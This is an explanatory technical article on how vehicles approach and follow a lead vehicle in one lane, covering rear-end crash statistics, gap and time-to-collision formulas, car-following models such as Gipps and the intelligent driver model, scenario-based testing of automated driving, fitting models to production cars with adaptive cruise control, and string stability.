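# Approaching and following another vehicle in one lane: how automated driving is modelled and tested, and where it fails

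## Approaching and following another vehicle in one lane

A vehicle that catches up with a slower one in its lane and does not overtake has to slow down, settle at a safe distance behind it and then match its speed changes, stopping if necessary. Traffic engineers call the later part of this car following. Human drivers do it for much of any journey on a busy road. Software now does it too, either as driver assistance, where a human must watch the road and step in when needed, or as an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within set conditions.

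When the manoeuvre goes wrong, the result is usually a rear-end crash. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts 1,748,481 rear-end crashes among the 6,138,359 crashes that American police reported in 2023, or 28.5%, more than any other type of collision. Rear-end crashes made up 27.2% of injury crashes but only 7.2% of fatal ones (2,701 crashes). *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles* (Wang, 2019) gives a similar overall share, 29.4%, for 2011 to 2015, but counts only crashes in which a passenger vehicle made the critical move. *Quick Facts 2024* counts 6,180,241 police-reported crashes for 2024. If the 2023 share held, about 1.76 million of those were rear-end crashes.

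### From open road to standstill

The manoeuvre starts with free driving. Nothing ahead constrains the vehicle, and it holds the speed that the driver or the software has chosen.

When a lead vehicle comes within range, the sensors have to detect it, and software has to identify it as a vehicle, determine that it is in the same lane and estimate its speed. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a typical production car in this respect. It has one mid-range radar, four short-range radars and a forward camera at the top of the windscreen, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its software combines the radar and camera data into one picture of the surroundings.

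During the approach, the follower is faster than the lead vehicle and must slow to match its speed before the gap closes. Steady following begins when the two speeds are roughly equal. The follower then makes small corrections, which engineers describe with a car-following model, an equation for the follower's acceleration or speed. If the lead vehicle stops, the follower brakes to a halt a few metres behind it. When the lead vehicle pulls away, the follower restarts, though many driver assistance systems wait for the driver to press a button or the accelerator if the stop lasted more than a few seconds.

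Not every encounter runs through all of these phases. In *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data*, Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues (2019) sorted US light-vehicle crashes into 36 scenarios by how the vehicles were moving and what made the crash imminent. Rear-end crashes are one of the nine groups of scenarios, and the simplest way to divide them is by whether the lead vehicle is stopped, driving at a steady lower speed, or braking. A slower lead vehicle leaves the follower the most time. A braking one can turn steady following into an emergency within a second or two, and a stopped one gives the follower no extra room, because it does not move forward while the follower slows.

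Two further cases combine these elements and matter a great deal on motorways. At the tail of a traffic jam, a driver at full speed meets vehicles that are stationary or braking to a stop, often beyond a bend or a crest. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stopped vehicle it had been hiding, which the follower will reach much sooner than the vehicle it had been tracking. Both fatal crashes in the NTSB report were cut-outs. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Chevrolet changed lanes quickly to avoid a stationary Honda, and the Ford behind it hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (33 m/s). In Philadelphia eight days later, a Hyundai swerved around two stopped cars, and the Ford behind it hit the nearer one at 72.4 mph.

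### Gap, time and deceleration

Let the follower drive at speed v and the lead vehicle at speed u, both in metres per second. The gap d is the distance from the follower's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper, in metres. The closing speed is v − u. Three more quantities come from these:

- Time headway = d / v. This is the time the follower needs, at its present speed, to cover the gap.
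- Time to collision (TTC) = d / (v − u). This is the time left before contact if neither vehicle changes speed. It has a finite value only while the follower is the faster of the two.
- Required deceleration = (v − u)² / (2d). This is the constant braking that would just avoid contact with a lead vehicle at constant speed. If the follower is not closing in, it is zero.

Braking at a constant rate b removes the closing speed v − u in (v − u)/b seconds. The closing speed averages half its starting value over that time, so the gap shrinks by (v − u)²/(2b). Setting this reduction equal to d and solving for b gives the last formula.

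Take a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) that is 50 m behind the vehicle ahead.

| | Lead vehicle at 20 m/s | Lead vehicle stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 10 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Time headway | 1.7 s | 1.7 s |
| Time to collision | 5 s | 1.7 s |
| Required deceleration | 1 m/s² | 9 m/s² |

With the lead vehicle at 20 m/s, gentle braking for ten seconds is enough. The follower covers 250 m in that time and the lead vehicle 200 m, which closes the 50 m gap between them. With the lead vehicle stopped, the closing speed is three times as high, so the TTC falls to a third and the required deceleration rises ninefold, to 9 m/s². This is close to the physical limit, since tyres on a dry road can deliver about 9 or 10 m/s². *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of dozens of such measures, includes the brake threat number, which is the required deceleration divided by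 the deceleration available. Once it reaches 1, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. If the available braking is 9 m/s², the brake threat number is 0.11 in the left-hand column and 1 in the right-hand one.

These figures assume that the brakes take effect immediately. A one-second delay makes very little difference in the slower-vehicle case, where the gap shrinks to 40 m and the required deceleration rises to 1.25 m/s². In the stopped-vehicle case, the same delay reduces the gap to 20 m and raises the required deceleration to 22.5 m/s², which no road car can achieve.

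The formula also gives only the braking needed to avoid a collision, which leaves no gap between the two cars at the end. *Criticality Metrics* gives a variant that leaves a chosen time gap t by replacing d with d − u·t. To finish one second behind the lead vehicle at 20 m/s, the car in the example can close the gap by only 30 m and must brake at about 1.7 m/s².

If the lead vehicle is braking, the follower has to match that deceleration and also remove the closing speed. If the lead vehicle brakes from 20 m/s at 2 m/s², the follower needs 2 + 1 = 3 m/s². This sum overestimates the deceleration needed when the lead vehicle brakes hard enough to stop first. At 6 m/s², the lead vehicle stops after 33 m. With the initial gap of 50 m, the follower has 83 m to stop from 30 m/s, which takes 5.4 m/s² rather than 7.

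TTC can miss the danger of following too closely. Two cars at 30 m/s with 6 m between them have an infinite TTC because neither is catching the other, but their headway is only 0.2 s, and any braking by the first would probably cause a crash. As *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) points out, headway ignores how the lead vehicle is moving, which is why it is 1.7 s in both columns of the table. But headway is easy to explain to drivers. According to *Criticality Metrics*, regulators in several countries use it for recommended distances and as a threshold for fines.

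Published headways also may not be directly comparable, because authors measure them differently. *Assessing the Criticality* uses the gap between the vehicles, excluding the lead vehicle's length. *The impact of the following vehicles behaviors on the car following behaviors* (2025) measures from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next. With the second definition, the example's 1.7 s headway becomes 1.8 s behind a 4.5 m car and 2.2 s behind a 16.5 m articulated lorry, although the gap is the same.

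### Who has to respond when the lead vehicle brakes

Several functions can brake a car as it approaches or follows another vehicle, and they differ less in hardware than in who is responsible. The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

| Function | SAE level | What it does when the lead vehicle brakes | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
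| Automatic emergency braking (AEB) | 0 | Nothing until a collision looks imminent, then brakes hard | The driver |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | 1 | Slows to keep the set headway, within limits | The driver, who also steers |
| Partial automation | 2 | Slows as ACC does, and steers | The driver, who must supervise throughout |
| ADS, conditional | 3 | Performs the whole task | The system, but a human must take over on request |
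| ADS, high or full | 4 and 5 | Performs the whole task | The system, even if no human reacts |

AEB is a backstop that Wang describes as a pair of functions: crash imminent braking, which applies the brakes when the driver has not touched the pedal, and dynamic brake support, which adds force when the driver has pressed too lightly. The US standard for cars and light trucks, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers the same two failures. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* is the final rule that introduced this standard, with its own test speeds and pass rules.

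ACC is a convenience function. It may well prevent crashes by keeping a sensible headway, but the Mach-E's manual warns owners that it is not a collision avoidance system. Partial automation adds steering, and Ford's BlueCruise lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on approved motorways, but the driver must still watch the road as closely as with ACC. This is easy to misunderstand, because a car that steers and brakes by itself for an hour seems to be in full control of the driving.

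The functions also do not always back each other up. The NTSB found that a driver of the Mach-E could switch AEB off and still use BlueCruise. Above 65 mph (29 m/s), ACC was designed not to slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford's reason was that at long range software can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. The car in the worked example, at 30 m/s, is just above this threshold. With this design, ACC would handle the approach to a vehicle moving at 20 m/s but would not react to one that had been stationary all along, leaving AEB and the driver a total of 1.7 seconds to respond.

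With an ADS, the system rather than the driver has to respond within the same 1.7 seconds. At Level 3, a human must still take over when asked, but a request made at that moment would come too late, so the system must either handle the stopped vehicle on its own or already have left a longer gap.

### From a description to a single test

Developers of driver assistance have traditionally shown that a system is safe by driving it a great many kilometres. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) consider this too expensive at higher levels of automation and propose deliberately varying the driving situations instead. The obstacle they identify is that safety experts need a situation described in ordinary language to discuss its hazards, whereas a simulator needs numbers. A description such as "the lead vehicle brakes" therefore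 can't be tested until it is expressed in numbers.

They describe the same situation at three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes it in words, in this case a car following a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, such as lane width, curve radius and each vehicle's position along the lane, and gives each one a range. It can also include the probability of each value. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. A concrete scenario picks one value from every range, and only this version can be run on a track or in a simulator.

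Even a few parameters can produce thousands of combinations. In *Lead vehicle and slow*, a scenario from Foretellix, which makes test software for automated vehicles, the vehicle under test can start at 0 to 150 km/h, 1 to 5 seconds behind a lead vehicle whose speed relative to it is between −70 and +35 km/h. The lead vehicle then slows, and the software tracks decelerations from 0.5 to 3 m/s². At the step sizes Foretellix uses to record coverage, these four parameters give 15 × 11 × 8 × 5 = 6,600 combinations, though some are impossible because the lead vehicle would have to be driving backwards. The lead vehicle can also be any of eight types, from a bicycle to a full-trailer truck.

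The choice of ranges also limits what a test programme can find. The worked example with the lead vehicle at 20 m/s has a relative speed of −36 km/h, which is within Foretellix's limits, but the version with a stopped lead vehicle is outside them, at −108 km/h. Testing the stopped vehicle requires a separate scenario, because this one never produces that case, however many times a developer runs it.

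The parameter ranges of a logical scenario can come from regulation or from recorded driving. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane keeping system. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers record a motorway drive, extract concrete scenarios from the data and assign each one to a logical scenario whose ranges contain its values. If none fits, they create a new logical scenario.

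A concrete scenario becomes a test case when pass and fail criteria are added, under the definition that *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes from the international standards document ISO/PAS 21448. The choice of criteria can decide the result. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s starts 50 m behind a vehicle moving at a steady 20 m/s and holds its speed for four seconds, which reduces the gap to 10 m. If the car then brakes at 6 m/s², it matches the lead vehicle's speed with 1.7 m to spare. It passes a test that requires only that the vehicles don't touch, but fails one that also sets a minimum headway, because its headway at that moment is less than a tenth of a second.

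## Models of how a vehicle follows the one ahead

The required deceleration is only a minimum. A car-following model uses an equation to give how hard a driver or an ACC system actually brakes, and when. Most models take three inputs (the follower's speed v, the lead vehicle's speed u and the gap d) and return an acceleration or a new speed several times a second. Traffic engineers wrote the classic models to simulate human drivers, but a good model of a driver can also control a car, because an ACC system has the same inputs; its radar measures the gap and the closing speed. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) describes a model that engineers have already installed in test cars.

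### Gipps and Newell

Peter Gipps built his 1981 model around the possibility that the lead vehicle will brake to a stop at any moment. The follower therefore keeps to a speed from which it could still stop in time. Hou, Kusari and Lin (2025) write the model out in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*. The speed one reaction time τ from now is the smaller of two values:

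- Free speed = v + 2.5aτ · (1 − v/v₀) · √(0.025 + v/v₀)
- Safe speed = −bτ + √(b²τ² + b · [2(d − d₀) − vτ + u²/b̂])

The free speed applies on an open road, where the car accelerates at a rate set by a until it reaches the desired speed v₀. In the safe speed, b is the hardest braking the follower will use, b̂ is its estimate of the lead vehicle's hardest braking, and d₀ is the gap it keeps at a standstill. The term u²/b̂ is twice the lead vehicle's stopping distance. The formula explicitly includes the reaction time, allowing for the distance the follower covers before it brakes, plus a margin of half a reaction time.

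In the running example, a car travels at 30 m/s, 50 m behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The reaction time is 1 s, the standstill gap is 2 m and both braking rates are 6 m/s². The safe speed is 22.8 m/s, so the car has to slow by about 7 m/s in the next second, although braking at 1 m/s² would be enough if the lead vehicle held its speed. If the lead vehicle braked at 6 m/s², it would stop in 33 m, leaving the follower 81 m to stop in. From 30 m/s the follower needs 105 m, of which it covers 30 m during the reaction time and 75 m while braking.

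Gordon Newell's model of 2002 has no braking rule at all. The follower repeats the lead vehicle's path, a fixed time τ later and a fixed distance L further back, unless that would take it above its desired speed. Its position at time t is the smaller of:

- its own position at t − τ, plus v₀τ
- the lead vehicle's position at t − τ, minus L

Here L is the lead vehicle's length plus the standstill gap, and τ is both the reaction time and the time headway. With τ = 1.5 s, a lead vehicle 4.5 m long, a standstill gap of 2 m and a desired speed of 30 m/s, the car in the example continues at 30 m/s for 1.8 seconds and then drops to 20 m/s instantly. No real car can do that, so the model is no use for judging whether a particular car would have stopped in time. It is still useful for queues, because L/τ is the speed at which a slowdown travels backwards through them. Here that speed is 16 km/h, close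 to the 15 km/h that *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) gives for stop-and-go waves on motorways.

### The intelligent driver model

The same paper by Treiber and colleagues introduced the intelligent driver model (IDM). Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model*, count 3,458 citations of it, more than for any other classic car-following model. It gives the acceleration directly:

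- Acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d\*/d)²]
- Desired gap d\* = d₀ + vT + v(v − u) / (2√(ab))

The term 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ accelerates the car towards its desired speed v₀. It equals 1 at a standstill, which gives the maximum acceleration a, and falls to 0 at v₀. The term (d\*/d)² represents braking and grows quickly once the gap d is shorter than the desired gap d\*. The desired gap is the standstill gap d₀, plus the distance covered in the time headway T, plus an allowance for closing speed that depends on the comfortable braking rate b. If the lead vehicle is pulling away, the allowance is negative, and most versions of the model stop d\* from falling below d₀.

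The allowance contains the model's braking strategy. Treiber and colleagues show that in a fast approach to a stationary obstacle, the car brakes at roughly r²/b, where r is the required deceleration. If r is 1 m/s² and b is 1.5 m/s², the car brakes at only 0.7 m/s², less than it needs, and r rises as the obstacle gets closer. If r is 3 m/s², the car brakes at 6 m/s², more than it needs, and r falls. In both cases the braking tends towards b. The equation has no reaction time, which is why Kesting and colleagues can say that the IDM stays safe even with T set to zero. Any delay has to be added to the model, and *SEIDM* (Yao and Luo, 2026) adds one of 1 second.

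For the running example, the IDM is given a desired speed of 33.3 m/s, a headway of 1.5 s, a standstill gap of 2 m, an acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 1.5 m/s². The desired gap is then 2 + 45 + 122.5 = 169.5 m, more than three times the actual 50 m. The braking part is (169.5/50)² = 11.5 and the free-road part is 0.3, so the model gives a deceleration of about 11 m/s². This is more than tyres can deliver on a dry road, and 1 m/s² would suffice.

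Part of the reason is that the IDM's allowance multiplies the closing speed by the follower's whole speed, v(v − u), whereas the braking needed to match a moving vehicle depends on (v − u)². The two are equal behind a stationary obstacle. Behind a vehicle at 20 m/s, v is three times the closing speed, and squaring makes the braking nine times too high, so this term alone gives 9 × 1²/1.5 = 6 m/s². The other 5.5 m/s² arises because the model adds the 47 m for headway and standstill before squaring. Kesting and colleagues explain the design as a guard against the worst case, in which the driver ahead suddenly brakes as hard as possible to a stop. Human drivers mostly trust that this won't happen, which is how so many follow at less than a second without crashing.

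The excessive braking eases to about 3 m/s² within a second as the closing speed shrinks. By then, the car has slowed by nearly 6 m/s, and everyone behind it has had to respond.

### Corrections for a sudden short gap

Gaps usually become very short because another car changes lanes into the space ahead. Kesting and colleagues simulate a car travelling at 80 km/h when another car at the same speed moves in 10 m ahead of it. The gap is not shrinking, so the required deceleration is zero, but the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brakes at 8 m/s², which they set as the physical limit.

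Their correction compares the IDM with a more optimistic calculation, the constant-acceleration heuristic, which assumes that the lead vehicle will go on doing what it is doing now. For a slower lead vehicle at constant speed, this gives exactly the required deceleration, −(v − u)²/(2d). Where the IDM brakes harder than the heuristic, the corrected acceleration is:

(1 − c) · IDM + c · [heuristic + b · tanh((IDM − heuristic)/b)]

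The "coolness factor" c is 0.99. Because tanh never goes below −1, the model can brake only slightly harder than the heuristic's rate plus the comfortable rate b. In the running example, the heuristic contributes 1 m/s², the tanh term 1.5 and the remaining 1% share of the IDM 0.1, for a total of 2.6 m/s² instead of the IDM's 11. In the 80 km/h simulation, braking stays within 2 m/s².

In a real emergency, such as when a car at 110 km/h is only 10 m behind one at 80 km/h, the original and corrected models both brake at close to the maximum. The corrected model eases off sooner and gets within 4 m of the other car, compared with 5.5 m for the original. The smaller margin is a drawback, but it seems a reasonable trade-off for not braking hard at every lane change.

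Other revisions address different faults, and some create new ones. Derbel and colleagues add 0.4v²/b to the desired gap so that the car starts braking earlier. This would add 240 m in the running example. When Yao and Luo simulated a motorway with this version, the extra distance was so large that most of the vehicles never moved. Yao and Luo's own model multiplies the IDM's braking term by a risk factor, based on either TTC or headway, whichever is worse relative to its threshold. It is meant to shorten the IDM's long gaps at high speed, and it does little when a gap is suddenly short. With their preferred setting, the braking in the example drops only from about 11.1 to 10.4 m/s².

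### The control law in adaptive cruise control

A typical ACC law is simpler than any of these. It corrects the error in the gap and the error in speed, each in proportion:

Acceleration = k₁ · (d − vT) + k₂ · (u − v)

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses this constant-headway law with T = 1.5 s and gains published by Milanés and Shladover in 2014, k₁ = 0.23 s⁻² and k₂ = 0.07 s⁻¹. In the running example, the gap is 5 m longer than the law's 45 m target, so the gap term gives +1.15 m/s², the speed term gives −0.7 m/s², and the car at first speeds up slightly. It begins to brake after about 0.2 s and reaches 2.8 m/s² of braking shortly before 3 s. The gap falls to 22 m before settling at 30 m. The response is comfortable but late. Behind a stopped vehicle, the same law initially brakes at less than 1 m/s², when 9 m/s² is needed.

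This law belongs to a wider family that sets the acceleration to α[V(d) − v] + λ(u − v), where V(d) is the desired speed at gap d. The optimal velocity model of 1995 has only the first term, and the full velocity difference model of 2001 has both. The ACC law is the case where V(d) = d/T. None of these equations includes a reaction time or a limit on braking, so an engineer has to add both separately.

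### Learned models

All the models so far assume a form for driver behaviour and use data only to set the constants. In a learned model, the form comes from the data too. A neural network, for instance, can learn to predict acceleration from thousands of recorded trajectories, using the past few seconds of driving as well as the present moment. But nobody can tell by inspecting the network how it will respond to a gap that was absent from its training data, and working out its effect on a line of traffic requires special methods.

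Equation discovery is a compromise in which software searches for a formula that a person can read. In *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the classic models as a starting point, along with trajectories from two American and German motorway datasets and a third, exiD. The agent proposed formulas, checked where they went wrong and revised them. The final formula combines a response to closing speed, whose strength depends on the situation, with an adjustment towards the speed that suits the gap. The researchers then tested it on three other datasets against eleven existing models, fitting every model separately to each trajectory. Its gap error was lower than the best existing model's by 9% on driving data from Shanghai, 8% on data from a Californian motorway and 22% on data from Waymo, which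 runs an ADS.

Xu and colleagues caution that a low error on the data used for fitting measures how flexible a formula is, and may be little evidence that it describes how people drive. Their headline figures also come from fitting each trajectory. These figures show that the new formula can be fitted well to new data, but are weaker evidence that one set of constants would predict the next driver's behaviour.

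### Three jobs in testing

Testers use car-following models in three ways, and a model that suits one can be wrong for another.

In simulation, models usually control the surrounding traffic while the vehicle under test runs its own software. Common traffic simulators such as SUMO include the IDM. The traffic has to be realistic as a whole, including its bad drivers, because lead vehicles that always brake smoothly will never put the follower in difficulty. *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation* (2025) describes a method intended to match both individual vehicles and the overall flow.

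A model can also stand in for the vehicle under test. Manufacturers rarely share their control software, so researchers record a production car on the road, fit a model to the recordings and test it in far more situations than they could drive. For this purpose, the model has to match one particular car, especially when that car brakes hard.

A car-following model can serve as a baseline for evaluating a new controller. The baseline doesn't have to resemble any real car, but its settings can determine the result of the comparison. Yao and Luo report that their model cuts the steady gap at 95 km/h from the IDM's 103 m to 84 m. But the IDM's gap widens sharply as a car nears its desired speed, which they set to 100 km/h. With a desired speed of 120 km/h and the same 95 km/h limit on the road, the IDM's equation gives a gap of 57 m. A reference driver model, covered in later sections, is a stricter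 kind of baseline because it is used to determine which crashes an automated system should have avoided.

### Fitting a model to a production car

The usual way to set a model's constants is to fit them to a recording of one car following another. A computer feeds the lead car's recorded speed into the model, simulates the follower, measures the difference between the simulated and real follower, and adjusts the constants until that difference stops shrinking.

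How well a model fits depends on which error is measured. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) minimises the mean square error in speed. Hou and colleagues use the error in the gap as a fraction of the true gap, so a 1 m error counts ten times as much at 5 m as at 50 m. Collisions depend on the gap, which a model can get wrong even when it matches speed closely, because small speed errors in one direction add up.

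Rao, Seitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis and Mathematical Modeling of Car-Following Behavior of Automated Vehicles*, a study published by SAE, fitted models to traffic jam assist, a driver assistance function for low speeds. They drove three cars from the 2017 model year, a Tesla Model S, a Volvo S90 and a Mercedes E300, behind a Lexus. One speed profile of the Lexus supplied the data for fitting, and a different, randomised one tested the predictions, which is a better check than scoring a model on the data that shaped it. They compared three models:

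- The Gazis-Herman-Rothery model, from 1961, makes the acceleration proportional to the speed difference, scaled by powers of the follower's speed and the gap.
- The spring-mass-damper model, which was new, treats the two cars as if a spring and a damper joined them.
- The stationary time-to-collision model, also new, builds on TTC.

All three models predicted the cars' accelerations about equally well, but accurate predictions did not guarantee that a model's fitted constants were meaningful. The spring-mass-damper model's constants gave usable information on each car's delay and steadiness, while the stationary time-to-collision model's constants did not.

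In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted a model related to the ACC law to a 2015 luxury electric car at its shortest and longest following settings. Both fitted versions were string unstable, meaning a line of such cars could amplify some disturbances.

Much of the later work draws on shared recordings. *ULTra-AV* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts 13 datasets from six providers into one format. Most record driver assistance, chiefly ACC, and two come from Waymo's ADS. In most of the sets that report it, GPS position accuracy is between a few centimetres and about 0.3 m. To isolate car following, *ULTra-AV* keeps only gaps up to 120 m, speeds of at least 0.1 m/s and accelerations between −5 and +5 m/s². The follower's acceleration has a correlation of 0.02 to 0.71 with the speed difference and −0.08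 to 0.40 with the gap, and in most of the sets the correlation with the speed difference is stronger.

In their safety evaluation, Zhou and colleagues fitted the constant-headway law to six production cars with ACC from this collection, labelled A to F. The error in the table is the root mean square error in acceleration. The last two columns give the initial braking under each fitted law in the running example.

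| Car | Error (m/s²) | k₁ (s⁻²) | k₂ (s⁻¹) | Headway T (s) | Braking, lead at 20 m/s (m/s²) | Braking, lead stopped (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.121 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 1.378 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| B | 0.342 | 0.004 | 0.241 | 2.379 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| C | 0.272 | 0.001 | 0.308 | 0.467 | 3.0 | 9.2 |
| D | 0.336 | 0.006 | 0.249 | 2.002 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| E | 0.346 | 0.003 | 0.257 | 2.225 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
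| F | 0.256 | 0.012 | 0.168 | 2.424 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

In 12 of the 13 cleaned datasets, the standard deviation of the follower's acceleration is only 0.1 to 0.9 m/s², so even an error of 0.3 can be large relative to the variation the models are meant to explain.

Car C shows the risk of reading the constants literally. Its headway of 0.467 s is by far the shortest, yet it was the safest car in simulations by Zhou and colleagues, who attribute this, probably correctly, to its strong response to speed differences. But its gap gain is so low that a 10 m error in the gap changes the acceleration by only 0.01 m/s². The headway therefore has almost no effect on the fit, and may bear little relation to the distance the car actually keeps.

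Recent studies suggest that one set of constants per car isn't enough either. In *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded a Tesla Model Y with driver assistance active and fitted the full velocity difference model to the recordings. They found that the car began to follow a lead vehicle at about 90 m, and drove more smoothly and with shorter headways when following a car through an intersection than elsewhere. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) finds that, where automated and human-driven vehicles share the road, the type of the following vehicle accounts for much of the variation in IDM constants. Its fitting method gives an average gap error of 0.41 m, compared with 1.35 m for a conventional method. Those averages cover only the first two seconds of simulation, during which the new method's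 error grows from 0.21 to 0.61 m.

*Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) replaces the single best set of constants for each driver with a range of plausible sets. Once trained, a neural network produces this range in one step. The range suits safety work better than a best fit, which describes the middle of the range and misses the unusual values that lead to crashes.

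### Where the models mislead

Some models are built so that the follower never hits the vehicle ahead. In the IDM, braking grows without limit as the gap closes, and in Gipps' model the follower always keeps to a speed from which it can stop. Zhou and colleagues conclude in their review that collision-free models, including the IDM, are therefore unsuitable for evaluating driving safety. If every simulated driver follows such a model, the equations rule out rear-end crashes, so a run without them is not evidence that the driving is safe.

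The guarantee also depends on the car braking harder than any real car can. Behind the stopped vehicle in the running example, the IDM calls for braking at 68 m/s². Simulations therefore cap the braking, and the outcome depends on the cap. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) limits the IDM to 4 m/s² in its ACC scenarios. With that limit, the car in the example would hit the stopped vehicle at 22 m/s.

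Models that don't guarantee collision avoidance can crash in situations where human drivers did not. Hou and colleagues replayed 60 stretches of real motorway congestion, none of which had ended in a collision. Gipps' model, the IDM and its corrected version never hit the lead vehicle. The optimal velocity and full velocity difference models hit it in two of the 60, apparently because they don't enforce a minimum distance.

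Nearly all the models also assume perfect sensing. They receive the exact gap and closing speed from the first moment, with no missed detections and no uncertainty about which lane the other vehicle is in. Real sensing is more limited. At high speed, for example, the Mustang Mach-E's ACC does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. But a model fitted to that car's everyday following would brake for a stationary vehicle, because the equation treats a stopped car as a lead vehicle with u = 0.

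The hardest problem to fix is that parameters come mostly from mild driving. Hou and colleagues fitted the IDM to human drivers in congestion and got a headway of 2.05 s and comfortable braking of 0.5 m/s², compared with 0.97 s and 2.18 m/s² in earlier work on faster traffic. With the full set of congestion values, the IDM brakes at 31 m/s² in the running example instead of 11 m/s². The corrected version, fitted to the same recordings, gave a headway of 1.25 s. The fitted values therefore depend on both the model and the dataset, and it is risky to treat them as facts about drivers.

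The gap in the evidence is worse for production cars, because the Ultra-AV cleaning removes or smooths over any braking harder than 5 m/s². Much of what it discards is sensor error, but before that step two of the ACC datasets contained braking of 6.2 and 6.5 m/s², which a car can certainly produce. Behind a stopped vehicle, four of the six fitted laws in the table give more than 7 m/s², which is harder braking than their data could contain. A car following any of the six would still crash, at roughly 15 to 22 m/s, because a linear law brakes less as the closing speed falls. The real cars might do better if AEB steps in, or worse if ACC ignores the stationary vehicle, and recordings of ordinary following can't show which would happen.

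## Traffic jams and the amplification of braking along a line of cars

On a busy motorway, a car following another is also the lead vehicle for the car behind it. If every car slows slightly more than the one ahead, light braking at the front of a line can bring cars a few hundred metres back to a standstill. The drivers who stop there can't see why they had to. The place where cars stop then moves back along the road, against the direction of traffic, as a stop-and-go wave.

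A traffic jam can start without an accident or a junction. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which 22 cars drove round a closed track in a steady flow until small fluctuations in how people drove turned the flow into a jam.

Suppose a line of cars is travelling at 20 m/s and the lead car briefly slows by 2 m/s. In the first case, each car slows by 20% more than the car ahead. In the second, each slows by 10% less. The figures in the braking column are based on each car taking 5 seconds to slow down.

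| Position in line | Dip, growing 20% per car (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average braking (m/s²) | Dip, shrinking 10% per car (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle | 2.0 | 18.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 5th follower | 5.0 | 15.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 10th follower | 12.4 | 7.6 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 13th follower | 20.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

### The condition for string stability

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next. In the mathematical test, the lead vehicle's speed rises and falls slightly at a fixed frequency. The follower's speed comes to vary at the same frequency, and the amplification is the size of its swings divided by the size of the lead vehicle's. String stability requires an amplification no greater than one at every frequency. Any small disturbance is a mixture of such swings, so if the amplification exceeds one at any frequency,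 the part of the disturbance at that frequency can grow.

Engineers write the condition for string stability as |Γ(iω)| ≤ 1 for all ω, where ω is the frequency in radians per second and Γ, the transfer function, relates the follower's speed changes to the lead vehicle's. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* distinguishes this from plant stability, which means only that the cars settle down again when nothing disturbs them from outside. A car can be plant stable but string unstable, so its driver may notice nothing wrong while someone ten cars back is braking hard.

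For the ACC law described earlier, with gap gain k₁, speed gain k₂ and time headway T, the transfer function is:

Γ(iω) = (k₁ + i·k₂ω) / (k₁ − ω² + i·(k₁T + k₂)ω)

Requiring its size to be at most one, and cancelling terms, leaves ω² + k₁²T² + 2k₁k₂T − 2k₁ ≥ 0. Very slow swings, with ω close to zero, are the hardest case. The condition for them is:

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

With the published gains of 0.23 and 0.07 and a headway of 1.5 s, the left side is only 0.73. The law therefore amplifies slow disturbances, and it would need a headway of about 2.7 s to avoid this.

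### What headway and delay do

A longer headway helps because the gap a car aims for shrinks as it slows, and shrinks more when the headway is longer. If the lead vehicle slows by 2 m/s and the follower does the same one second later, the actual gap shrinks by 2 m. With a headway of 1.5 s, the target gap shrinks by 3 m, so the follower still has enough room. With a headway of 0.5 s, the target gap shrinks by only 1 m, so the follower ends up 1 m too close. It has to drop below the lead vehicle's speed to recover that metre, and the next car then has to respond to a larger drop in speed.

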